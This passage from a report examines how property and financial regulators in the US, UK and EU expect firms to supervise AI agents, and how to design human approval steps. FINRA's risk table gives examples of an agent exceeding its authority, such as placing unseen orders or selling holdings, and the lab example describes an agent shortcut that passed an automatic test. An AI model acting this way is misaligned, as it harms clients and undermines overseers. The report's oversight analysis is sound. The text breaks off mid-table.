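The RICS standard also requires firms to tell clients in writing, before using AI with a material impact, when and for what purpose they will use it. The terms of engagement must explain how a client can contest the use of AI, seek redress and opt out, if that is possible.

### Where the comparison with an assistant is untested

California's comparison is a good working rule, but its legal basis is uncertain. The statute makes it unlawful for any "person" to act as a broker or salesperson without a licence. "Person" includes corporations, companies and firms, and a salesperson must be a human being. Software is none of these, so it cannot obtain a licence or commit the offence of working without one. If an AI agent negotiates a sale, the broker, or perhaps the vendor, must have committed any offence.

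The rule most likely to apply to the broker is the ban on paying unlicensed people. Under the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate Law and Subdivided Lands Law* (2016), an older edition, a broker who employs or pays an unlicensed person, directly or indirectly, for licensed acts could lose their licence. A defence lawyer would point out that a chatbot is not a person and receives no pay. The regulator might reply that the broker pays the vendor, which is a corporation and therefore a person under the statute. On that reading, the vendor would be acting as an unlicensed broker, for which the 2016 edition sets a fine of up to $60,000 for a corporation. The advisory is much more limited. It holds the licensee and broker responsible for the software's errors and leaves the vendor out.

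One could also reasonably argue that the comparison is wrong and that an AI agent is a tool like any other. A licensee who negotiates by email is still the one negotiating. Likewise, if a licensee tells an AI agent what to offer and it writes the message, the licensee has made the decision. The dispute is about who chose the terms, which depends on how the firm sets up the work.

Suppose a seller's home is listed at $500,000. In the safest design, the AI agent drafts each reply to a buyer, and the licensee reads it, changes it if necessary and sends it. This is lawful on either view and follows the Department's advice to review and approve. In a second design, the licensee and seller agree that the software will decline any offer below $470,000 and invite a better one. A person chose the figure, but nobody considers the particular buyer, who might be offering cash and a quick completion.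 Lawyers could honestly disagree about whether this design is lawful. In a third, the AI agent may settle on any price above $470,000 and chooses its own counter-offers. This is very hard to distinguish from an assistant negotiating, and a firm using it in California would be relying on the word "may" in the Department's advisory.

The purpose of licensing favours the Department's view, since an entry test does little for clients if the person who passed it does not make the decisions. When an AI negotiates, the client can still complain about the licensee, and the regulator can still take away that person's licence, but these remedies help the client only after something has gone wrong.

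A limited search found no disciplinary case in which a regulator punished a licensee for letting AI do licensed work, but it may have missed cases, or regulators may have recorded them under another offence. The latter could happen in North Carolina, where the Real Estate Commission already tells licensees that they are responsible for statements in adverts they wrote with AI, and recommends internal audits. The commission's *Disciplinary Actions* from August 2026 includes a three-month suspension for the broker in charge of a firm. Two of the firm's brokers had advertised 72 acres as a "great opportunity" for builders, although an earlier soil study had found most of the land unsuitable for construction.

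The published decision does not mention AI, but a chatbot could easily have written the same advert. If one had, the Commission would not have needed to decide whether the software was an unlicensed assistant, because the advert was misleading and the broker in charge had allowed it. Regulators can deal with many AI mistakes this way, so the first AI cases may well concern advertising and supervision. Whether software can lawfully negotiate for a licensee could then remain undecided for years.

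## Who must supervise an AI agent in financial services

California law reserves particular steps in a property sale for licensees. Financial regulation also depends on licences, but it focuses less on which steps a person must perform than on who is responsible for the result. In the US, the UK and the EU, no general rule requires a person to approve everything an AI agent does for a retail client. US brokers must assign a qualified supervisor to each line of business, UK firms must make a named senior manager accountable, and EU law lets the client ask for a person.

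### What FINRA expects of US brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces conduct rules for US brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It publishes an annual report on what its examiners have seen. The 2026 edition, published in December 2025, added a chapter on generative AI, with a page on AI agents (FINRA, 2025).

FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements or interpretations of existing ones. It describes its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to an AI agent as they do to any other tool. A broker breaks no rule by ignoring the page on AI agents. But if an agent trades outside its instructions, an examiner will ask how the firm supervised it, and a firm that never considered the question will be in a weak position because FINRA had already raised it.

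FINRA lists seven risks. The examples and matching duties below are illustrations, because FINRA says only in general terms that its rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing can apply to generative AI.

| Risk FINRA names | What it could look like | Existing duty most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: the agent acts without a person's validation or approval | It places an order that nobody at the firm has seen | Supervision |
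| Scope and authority: it goes beyond what the user intended or allowed | Told to invest spare cash, it sells a holding to raise more | Supervision, and the rules on client authority |
| Auditability: its many steps are hard to trace or explain | The firm can produce the order but not the reason for it | Record-keeping |
| Data sensitivity: it stores, discloses or misuses private data | It pastes a client's account details into an outside search tool | Protection of customer information |
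| Domain knowledge: a general-purpose agent lacks industry knowledge | It overlooks the charge for leaving an annuity early | Best interest |
| Rewards: a badly designed goal leads it to harmful choices | It favours whichever product clients sign up for fastest | Best interest |
| The general risks of generative AI: bias, invented facts and loss of privacy | It tells a client that a fund guarantees her capital | Fair communications |

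Brokers can face the risk from rewards even if they don't train their own models, and few do. A vendor may have tuned its product to complete applications, or the broker may have chosen between two versions by counting sales. Either can produce the same bias, so a broker should ask what the vendor measured to decide that the agent worked.

FINRA then suggests that firms consider how to monitor the agent's access to systems and data, where to have a "human in the loop", how to track what the agent does and decides, and how to set guardrails that restrict it. FINRA leaves the answers to each firm, though other parts of the same report help with some of them.

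FINRA has seen firms give each account, including non-human accounts, only the access it needs. An AI agent's login is a non-human account, so if the agent only prepares applications, its login should not be able to move money. FINRA also mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model was in use at the time. A vendor can update a model overnight, so without that record, a broker investigating a June complaint about advice given in March may test a different system from the one that gave the advice.

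### The duties behind FINRA's list

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to the firm's business. The firm must write down its procedures and put a registered principal (a manager who has passed a further exam) in charge of each type of business. A principal must also review the firm's securities transactions, though the rule lets firms concentrate on the riskier ones. Brokers have therefore used review by exception for years, in which software flags unusual trades and a principal examines them.

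A broker could reasonably put an AI agent's trades through the same system, but the system's alarms may not suit those trades. Firms designed many of these alarms to catch human misconduct, such as a salesperson trading one client's account too often. An AI agent is more likely to make the same small mistake in 4,000 accounts, none of which looks unusual next to the others.

Under Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule, a broker that recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest and may not put its own interest first. The duty falls on the broker as well as its staff, so it still applies when software writes the recommendation. The rule also covers a series of recommendations that are each sensible but excessive together, as might happen with an agent that looks for a better fund every week.

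When brokers make a recommendation to a retail customer, federal record-keeping rules require them to keep the information they collect from and give to the customer, along with the identity of the person, "if any", responsible for the account. The phrase "if any" allows for accounts with no responsible individual.

FINRA is much less flexible about discretion, meaning the power to trade without asking the client each time. Under its Rule 3260, the client must first authorise a named individual in writing, and the firm must promptly approve each discretionary order and review the account often. The rule exempts choosing the time and price of an order that the client has specified, such as buying 100 shares of a particular company that day. An AI agent could make those choices. If it also chooses the shares, the broker has a problem, because software is not an individual whom the client can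 name. Naming an employee instead might satisfy the rule's wording, but only if that employee really controls what the agent does. A broker with open-ended discretion will usually also have to register as an investment adviser, which brings separate duties.

A principal must approve most material before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within a 30-day period. Letters and messages to fewer people need only supervision and later review. FINRA has said in its published answers on advertising that a chatbot's messages can fall into either class, depending on their nature and number of recipients. An individual conversation can therefore go ahead without prior approval, which avoids the conflict in the Realtors' template, where a person must review everything a chatbot sends. A standard greeting sent to every customer would still need approval.

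A firm keeps these duties when it buys the agent from a vendor. FINRA expects firms to have written procedures for supervising outsourced work, and it has observed effective practices such as examining how a vendor uses generative AI, changing a tool's default settings to meet the firm's obligations, and using contract terms to keep customer data out of a vendor's open-source AI tool. Changing the default settings may be the most useful of these practices for a small brokerage, because it can check them in an afternoon.

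FINRA says it will continue to engage with firms as AI agents develop. It was also revising parts of its rulebook under a programme started in spring 2025, so brokers should check for later notices before relying on the December text.

### The UK's named managers and its duty about outcomes

UK regulation deals less directly with individual trades and messages. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm divides responsibility for its main areas among named people, whom the FCA must approve. Each has a Statement of Responsibilities and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area. If the firm's AI agent gives unsuitable advice to hundreds of savers, the FCA can act against the firm, and also against the responsible manager if that person did not take reasonable steps.

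The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers in four areas: the design of products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. Firms must also monitor whether customers are getting those outcomes. A bank could follow all its procedures and still breach the Duty if customers regularly misunderstood what its AI agent was offering them.

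Neither regime requires the manager to review individual customers' cases, which is partly why both can accommodate AI. Mills concludes that the regimes work well when a person makes the decision, but less well in the last two of the five roles, where people only approve or observe.

| Role of the person | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Works well, with clear accountability | Works well, and existing methods can show good outcomes |
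| Consultant (AI recommends, person decides) | Works well, but people may need to challenge the output effectively | Works well, with some questions about fair value and suitability |
| Approver | Becomes more complex, because overseeing the process is harder | Becomes more complex, because consent and understanding are harder to show |
| Observer | Under pressure, because firms will struggle to show meaningful human control | Under pressure, because outcomes are harder to show and the existing form of consent may be insufficient |

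The difficulty in the last two rows is mostly proof. The senior manager remains accountable at every stage, but an opaque model that changes over time makes it harder to show what steps she took and whether they could have worked. On the Consumer Duty, Mills points out that an agent may make thousands of small decisions after the customer has consented once, and that harm may occur before the customer knows about it.

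Senior managers have always been responsible for conversations they never hear. The head of a bank's branch network cannot listen to 3,000 cashiers, and nobody thinks the regime fails for that reason. Software even keeps a fuller record than a cashier does. This suggests that the strain AI agents put on accountability is not as new as it seems. But one model can give the same wrong answer in every branch at the same time, whereas cashiers make different mistakes and some of them notice each other's.

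Mills's grading is a judgement based on submissions and discussions with the industry, not on cases in which either regime failed. None of the firms he heard from argued for changing the accountability model, but respondents wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps, and they stood to gain from it because it would make a manager's defence easier. He thinks better assurance tools and less opaque models could relieve some of the pressure. His third recommendation is that the FCA monitor how far firms move towards autonomous systems, clarify how its rules apply and expect firms to show that their controls work in operation as well as before launch. The FCA could do this within the existing framework.

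Another UK rule becomes harder to apply at an earlier stage, when the AI only makes recommendations. A firm needs authorisation to give regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. General guidance, such as explaining how pension charges work, is not regulated advice. Between the two is a recent category called targeted support, which lets authorised firms make suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of people with common characteristics.

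A conversation with software can cross these lines without anyone noticing, as when the leasing chatbot moved from facts to terms. A saver asks what a typical charge is, then mentions that hers is 1.1%, then asks whether she should move. A firm with permission only for guidance must stop the agent before it answers the last question. Mills notes that firms complain about this limit because a general-purpose chatbot outside the FCA's reach will answer that question.

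### The FCA's paper on good and poor practice

The FCA promised in March 2026 to publish examples of good and poor practice, as a parliamentary committee had recommended. It published them in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October and updated the page on 1 December. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the paper contains 20 short case studies and covers tools that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff as decision support.

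Like FINRA's page, the paper creates no new requirements. Its examples are illustrative, and each firm must decide what is proportionate for its own use of AI. In the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer introduced the paper and promised updates as the technology develops (Rusu, 2026). These updates may give UK firms more detail than any formal rule.

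Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists clearly defined oversight and escalation triggers among the features that well-run firms share. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* says the FCA wants oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. Some firms launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

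The most useful examples for a firm with a client-facing AI agent concern vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill, bereaved or in debt. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes a firm that kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. The FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on language models to detect vulnerability without proper testing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026).

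A firm can test whether its chatbot recognises a list of signs that a customer is vulnerable. Staff can write messages containing each sign and count how many the chatbot flags. Without a list, the chatbot will probably react to "my husband died last week", but it may not react to a customer who politely asks the same question four times because she cannot follow the answer.

The Paypers lists excluding vulnerable customers by default among the FCA's examples of poor practice, along with launching automated customer journeys without enough testing. It is therefore not acceptable for a firm to save on staff by turning away the customers who most need help from a person.

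According to The Paypers, the FCA also expects firms to report serious AI failures as incidents, even when they were caught in time. It wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for AI agents, presumably meaning that a firm's approval of an agent should lapse if the agent fails later checks. The regulator is implementing six of Mills's seven recommendations and plans a framework for the identity, authority and accountability of AI agents in finance. Until that framework exists, a UK firm must show with its own evidence that the person overseeing its agent makes a difference.

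### The EU's right to a person

EU law gives consumers something that neither FINRA nor the FCA provides in general form. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 revised the rules on financial services sold to consumers at a distance, such as online or by phone. It covers banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments, and EU countries had to apply it from 19 June 2026. It works through national law, so a firm has to check the version in force in each country where it sells.

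Before a consumer is bound by a contract, the firm must explain it to her, free of charge, well enough for her to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. The explanation must cover the contract's main features and its possible effects on her. If the firm uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated advice, she may request and obtain human intervention before she signs. After signing, she has this right only "in duly justified cases", a phrase that national regulators and courts will have to interpret. The person who intervenes must use the same language as the information she received before the contract, so a Lisbon firm that sells savings accounts in Finnish needs somebody who can explain them in Finnish.

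The right has two limits. First, some EU laws on particular products, such as mortgages, have their own rules on explanations, and these take precedence, so a firm has to classify its product before it knows which rules apply. Second, the consumer has to ask. If she never does, the Directive does not require anyone at the firm to read a conversation, check a recommendation or approve an application. General data-protection law adds a separate right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

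A right to speak to a person on request works well for customers who know they are confused. It helps much less when an AI agent gives a customer a fluent but wrong answer, because she has no reason to ask for a person. The firm may then cite the absence of a request as evidence that she was satisfied.

### The cost of requiring a person everywhere

Regulators could require a person to check every case for any mistakes by the AI agent that the client cannot see. The best argument against this is that most people have no adviser now. Only about 9% of UK consumers use traditional regulated advice, according to a May 2024 FCA survey cited by Mills. Mills also estimates that just 30% have life insurance or income protection. For most savers, the realistic alternative to an AI agent is doing nothing or asking a chatbot that no financial regulator supervises.

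The cost of checking falls hardest on people with small savings. An adviser who spends three hours on a pension switch at £150 an hour charges £450. If the switch cuts the annual charge from 1.1% to 0.5%, a client with a £60,000 pension saves £360 in the first year and recovers the fee in about 15 months. A client with a £5,000 pension saves £30 a year and needs 15 years to recover it, so no adviser could honestly recommend that she pay for the advice.

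The 9% figure does not show how many people need advice and lack it, because many of the other 91% have little to invest or do not want advice. Mills does, however, find demand for AI strongest in debt advice, pensions and investments. Wider access also does little good if the advice is bad. For example, a saver who leaves a good pension because an AI agent misread it would have been better off with no advice.

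Still, if strict rules make a regulated AI agent too expensive to offer, some customers will use a free, unregulated chatbot instead and lose their right to compensation. Mills reports that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. According to The Paypers, only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on such advice. The FCA has asked the companies that provide these tools to add clear disclaimers.

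The cost depends on what the person has to do. In the example above, a trained reviewer who spends 15 minutes checking a few dangerous points would cost £37.50 at the adviser's rate, and even the client with £5,000 would recover that in 15 months. A firm can also afford to provide a person on request, as in the EU, if few clients ask. It cannot afford full human advice alongside the software for small accounts. The access argument is therefore a strong objection to requiring an adviser to redo every case, but a much weaker objection to a short check of cases where an error would be expensive or permanent.

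### One pension switch under three sets of rules

Suppose a woman of 57 has 60,000, in pounds, dollars or euros, in a pension from a former employer. A firm's AI agent compares it with the firm's own plan and finds that switching would save 0.6 percentage points a year. It recommends the switch, fills in the forms, collects her electronic signature and sends the instruction. The old pension includes a guarantee that would have given her a much higher income from 65. The guarantee appears in a letter from 1998 but not in the data the agent received, and she loses it when the money is transferred.

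In the US, this would be a rollover from a workplace plan into an individual retirement account. If a broker recommends it, Regulation Best Interest applies to the choice of account as well as to the investments. The broker must consider the reasonable alternatives, including leaving the money where it is, so it needs to know what the old plan offers. Rule 3110 requires a principal to supervise this business, but not necessarily to read this client's file before the transfer. Retirement law may impose further duties. The old plan will normally act only on the client's request, so the agent cannot complete the move without her. Once the money arrives, the rule on discretion would restrict the agent from choosing the investments by itself.

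Under UK law, the agent has made a personal recommendation, so the firm needs permission to give regulated advice and the switch must be suitable for her. If guaranteed benefits of this kind are worth more than £30,000, the old provider must also check that she has taken regulated advice before it releases the money. This check is meant to prevent exactly this loss, and it could well bring the 1998 letter to light. For a final-salary pension, the FCA also requires a pension transfer specialist, a qualified individual, to give or check the advice. This is a rare financial rule that, like property licensing, reserves a step for a particular kind of person.

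If the guarantee is worth less than the threshold, the client depends on the general regimes. Guarantees in old pensions are a well-known risk, so the firm would struggle to argue under the Consumer Duty that the harm was unforeseeable. The responsible senior manager would have to show what they did about it. It would be good evidence that the firm tested the agent on pensions with hidden guarantees and made it stop whenever it could not rule one out. A record that a member of staff clicked "approve" on a screen showing only the £360 saving would be weak evidence.

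In the EU, the answer depends first on whether national law allows the transfer and whether the new plan is a personal pension sold at a distance. If it is, the firm has to explain the effects of the new contract, and the saver may ask for a person before she signs. She sees no reason to do so, because the agent has told her that she will save €360 a year, but an experienced employee would probably ask about guarantees within a few minutes. She can withdraw from a personal pension contract within 30 days instead of the usual 14, but the old provider may not take the money back on the old terms. UK savers who cancel a transfer can face the same problem.

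| | US broker | UK firm | EU firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible inside the firm | The principal supervising that business | The senior manager for that area | Depends on the product and national law |
| Must a person see this switch before the money moves? | Not under a general rule | Not in general, but a pension transfer specialist must for a final-salary pension | Only if she asks |
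| What might reveal the guarantee in time | The comparison with staying in the old plan | The old provider's check, above £30,000 | A conversation with a member of staff |

A firm that sells in all three markets could use one design. The agent compares the pensions, prepares the forms and checks the documents for things a client cannot get back: guarantees, exit charges, an employer's contributions and the age at which she may draw the money. If the documents settle every item, the switch can go to the client for approval. If any item is missing or unclear, a qualified person reads the file and speaks to her before any money moves. The agent must stop when information is missing, because the data it received about this pension was incomplete but contained no errors.

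## Designing an approval step in which a person really decides

A qualified person who reviews a pension file before a transfer protects the client only if she understands what the AI agent did, has the relevant documents and can stop the transfer. Rules on automated decisions in California, the EU and the UK include similar conditions. The rules cover fewer steps than a firm might expect, but their conditions are a good specification for any approval step.

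### What counts as a human decision

California has the most precise test. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business does the latter if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". As the law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the rule, human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

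- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules. This gives firms a reason to involve people properly, but also a reason to claim they have done so when they haven't.

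PYMNTS reports that the rules cover "significant decisions", which include providing or denying housing and financial or lending services. Businesses that use the technology for such decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Most small brokerages are exempt because the state's privacy act does not cover them, and the act also excludes much of the customer data that banks hold under federal privacy law. One commenter asked the agency to put AI back into the definition of the technology. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments, that the definition already includes technology that uses AI.

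Suppose a large property manager in Sacramento uses software that scores rental applications and recommends refusing anyone below 60. A nurse scores 54. An employee sees the number in red and clicks "decline". He has the authority to accept her, but he looks only at the score, so he fails the second condition. Her file contains a contract for a better-paid job that began after the tax return the software used. If he had read the contract, known that the score relied on last year's income and still refused her, the decision would have been his.

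The property manager could instead automate the decision and let applicants appeal. Consumers have a right to opt out of significant automated decisions, but the National Law Review notes that this right is limited where the business offers an appeal. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the person who hears the appeal must know how to interpret the system's output and have the authority to change the decision. Appeals need far fewer reviewers, because most people who are refused never appeal. They don't suit rentals well, though, because the flat will probably have been let to someone else before an applicant wins an appeal.

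### The European tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Firms may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

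Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for a firm to avoid the article by adding a person at the end. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse almost every loan application.

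The judgment matters for any firm whose staff approve scores or recommendations from a vendor's software. If its reviewers have followed the software in all of the last 500 cases, the firm will struggle to show that they decided anything, even though the software may have been right every time. The firm would need to know what its reviewers do when the software is wrong, and it can find out by placing known mistakes (seeded errors) among the items they review.

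The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and any assessment of this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act lets firms automate significant decisions in more circumstances than EU law does, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Parliament left "meaningful" largely undefined, so a UK firm could sensibly adopt California's three conditions.

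Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. An AI agent that books viewings is not normally high-risk.

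These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

A firm can build the same approval step for all of these laws:

| What the reviewer needs | Main source | What the firm has to provide |
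|---|---|---|
| To understand the output | California; AI Act, Article 14 | Training on what the software uses, what it ignores and where it has failed |
| To weigh other information | California | The source documents on the same screen, and time to read them |
| To be able to change the result | California; AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A refusal that takes no more clicks or permission than an approval |
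| To resist following the software by habit | AI Act, Article 14 | Checks on whether reviewers catch known mistakes |
| To hear from the person affected | GDPR, Article 22; UK Act | A way for the client to add facts and have someone reconsider |

According to Lowenstein Sandler, California's rules require human oversight to be substantive and documented. A reviewer can write a line such as "new job contract read, income recalculated, application accepted" in ten seconds.

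### Before, during or after the action

Most steps an AI agent takes are not significant decisions in the legal sense, so the firm has to choose which steps need a person's decision. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer published by the research institute Data & Society, offers useful fieldwork on this from a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Brokerage is very different work, but the scientists had the same problem as a licensee. The agents did a lot of work quickly, and some of the mistakes looked like good results.

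Passi and Singh distinguish three oversight practices. In steering, people set the agent's permissions, give it context and revise its plan before it starts. In real-time monitoring, they watch the agent as it runs, and it must wait for approval at certain points. In post-hoc auditing, they review the finished work and the records behind it. Passi and Singh found that research and products concentrate on auditing, which may reveal a failure only after it has done harm.

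People who use agents every day seem to have learned the value of steering them on their own. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they restricted their agents in advance, planned the work with them, watched them and reviewed the results. A firm can also set restrictions and plan the work before it uses an agent with clients, and nobody will have to review the actions it has forbidden.

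For the actions that remain, a firm can follow Mills and match the control to the value at stake and how easily it can undo the action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds that designers should explicitly assign each kind of action a form of oversight. Low-risk navigation, for example, might need only a log and a check afterwards.

Firms can better judge whether a step is reversible by asking who would have to agree to undo it than by checking whether the software has an undo button, as they often do. A brokerage can reschedule a viewing with an apology, but it needs the seller's cooperation to cancel an accepted offer and a bank's to recover a payment.

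| Step | What undoing it takes | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a viewing | A message and an apology | Review by exception |
| Chasing documents over several weeks | A polite message, unless a deadline has passed | Review by exception, with an alarm for deadlines |
| Answering a client in a live chat | A correction, if the client has not yet acted on the answer | Supervision while the agent runs, at least at first |
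| Sending an offer | The seller's cooperation, and the seller still knows the price | Approval before action |
| Moving savings into a fixed-term account | The bank's consent, often with a charge | Approval before action |
| Changing the account that will receive a deposit | Recovering money from a possible fraudster | Approval by someone who has phoned the payee on a known number |

Supervising the agent while it runs is the hardest of the three to do well. Passi and Singh call real-time monitoring "exceptionally difficult" because the person must interpret information quickly while the agent is still changing its plan. One employee can probably follow two live chats, but certainly not twenty. Live supervision makes sense in the first weeks of a new service, or when the firm can slow the agent down.

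A firm can also make a step easier to undo, which often takes less work than reviewing it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that systems prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task permits. If an email waits ten minutes in an outbox, a licensee has time to stop it. A bank could send £1 to a new account and wait for the saver to confirm that it arrived before sending the rest.

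### What a review costs and what it saves

The figures in this example are all invented. An AI agent gets 3% of its viewing bookings wrong, and each mistake costs $20 in wasted time. It gets 1% of its offer letters wrong, and each mistake costs $10,000, perhaps because the agent offered too much or left out a condition. A reviewer paid $60 an hour needs two minutes to check a booking and 15 minutes to check a letter, and catches 80% of the errors in both.

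A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss than it costs:

error rate × loss per error × chance of catching the error > cost of the review

| | Booking | Offer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without review | 3% × $20 = $0.60 | 1% × $10,000 = $100 |
| Loss prevented by a review | 80% × $0.60 = $0.48 | 80% × $100 = $80 |
| Cost of the review | $2 | $15 |
| Net result per item | $1.52 lost | $65 gained |

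The agent makes mistakes three times as often with bookings, but reviewing every booking would waste money because even a perfect reviewer could save only 60 cents on each.

Reviewing only the exceptions can still save money on bookings. Suppose an alarm flags 50 of every 1,000 bookings, for instance because two viewings overlap, and those 50 include 20 of the 30 errors. Checking them costs $100, and the reviewer catches 16 errors, which saves $320.

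The same method would be a mistake for the letters. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of every 1,000 letters, and those 100 contain six of the ten errors. Checking the flagged letters costs $1,500 and prevents $48,000 of losses on average. Reading the other 900 would cost $13,500 and prevent another $32,000 of losses, so the firm should read all 1,000.

The 80% catch rate is the least certain figure. Experiments on missed errors suggest that people can do much worse when a system is usually right. In this example, reviewing a letter is worth the cost if it catches more than 15% of errors, so even a bored reviewer who catches 20% saves the firm money. But eight of the ten bad letters then go out, and losses are $80,000 per 1,000 letters instead of $20,000. A firm that asks only whether review is worth its cost will keep a review step that misses most errors.

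Spending more time to improve the review can therefore be worth the cost. An hour-long review that catches 80% of errors leaves a net gain of $20 a letter, compared with $5 for a 15-minute review that catches 20%. Adding a second review is less worthwhile. After a good first review, the remaining expected loss is $20 a letter, so an equally good second review would prevent $16 of losses and cost $15. In practice it would prevent less, because the second reviewer is likely to miss some of the same errors.

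The calculation also depends on whose losses the firm counts. The firm owes its clients reasonable care, so it should count their losses as well as its own. If clients bear $9,000 of each $10,000 error, a review saves the firm only $8 and costs it $15, so a firm that counted only its own losses would stop reading offer letters.

Delay also costs money. If waiting for approval loses one purchase in 200, and each lost purchase costs the buyers $10,000, the delay costs an average of $50 a letter, which is most of the $65 gain. The brokerage might do better to have someone on duty in the evening than to make its daytime review more thorough.

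If a step could cause a client to lose her home or most of her pension, a person should approve it before the agent acts, even if the average loss is small, because the average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are.

### Approving the plan as well as the result

An approver can see the agent's plan before it starts, its finished work, or its progress at several points in between. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such choices affect the people supervising. They compared four strategies with 48 participants, who oversaw agents operating a computer on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely they engaged the person.

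The agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they were visible. The choice of strategy affected the number of problems people faced more reliably than their ability to correct them. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust.

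Chen and colleagues also found from participants' accounts that people needed more than the controls to intervene. They had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a particular moment required their judgement. This suggests that a firm should mark those moments in advance and make them look different from routine confirmations.

Forty-eight people is a small sample for comparing four strategies, and the participants were not licensees handling a client's money. The result about plans is still plausible, because a reviewer who deletes a bad step from a plan doesn't have to catch it while the agent is working. For a home purchase, the plan might read: "Compare these five recent sales, draft an offer of up to $475,000 that depends on a mortgage, and hold it for review." A licensee can see in a few seconds that one of the five sales was between relatives. She still has to read the drafted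 offer, since the agent may not follow the plan.

The timing of checks also affects speed. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that agents typically ask for confirmation only at the end, when one early error may force the user to start again. Confirming every step avoids this but is tedious. The researchers watched eight people, who tended to confirm, diagnose the error, correct it and redo the work. They then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time. In a test, 39 of 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average.

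The model optimises only for time, and a regulated firm has other concerns too, but the idea still applies well. When an AI agent switches a saver's account, the best place for an early check is after it has chosen the account and before it fills in the application. If it has misunderstood when she needs the money, any work after that choice is wasted. The transfer needs its own approval at the end, whether or not this saves time.

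### What the reviewer should see

Showing the reviewer everything the agents did does not work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a system of five agents had to name the two US cities where presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

Better displays help, but perhaps less than they seem to. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned record of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A firm that tests a new review screen by asking staff whether they like it may therefore choose one that is more pleasant to use but doesn't make their reviews more accurate.

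Showing only the result does not work either. In the biology laboratory, one agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly instead. By chance that fly was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An AI agent that valued a flat from one recent sale could similarly be right by luck, and then be badly wrong about the flat next door.

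The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a practical way to check another task. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both on one graph. If the lines did not alternate, he could see at a glance that something was wrong with the data. The graph would not have revealed an error that shifted every label by one video frame, but it let him quickly check the data against something he knew about flies, without reading the log.

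A licensee needs similar cues for an offer letter. Suppose the buyers have said that they will pay up to $475,000 and that the purchase must depend on their getting a mortgage. The agent drafts an offer of $468,000 and leaves the mortgage condition out. A screen that shows "$468,000, within limit" beside a green button draws attention to the part that is right. A better screen sets each instruction from the buyers next to the matching words in the letter:

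| The buyers' instruction | The draft letter |
|---|---|
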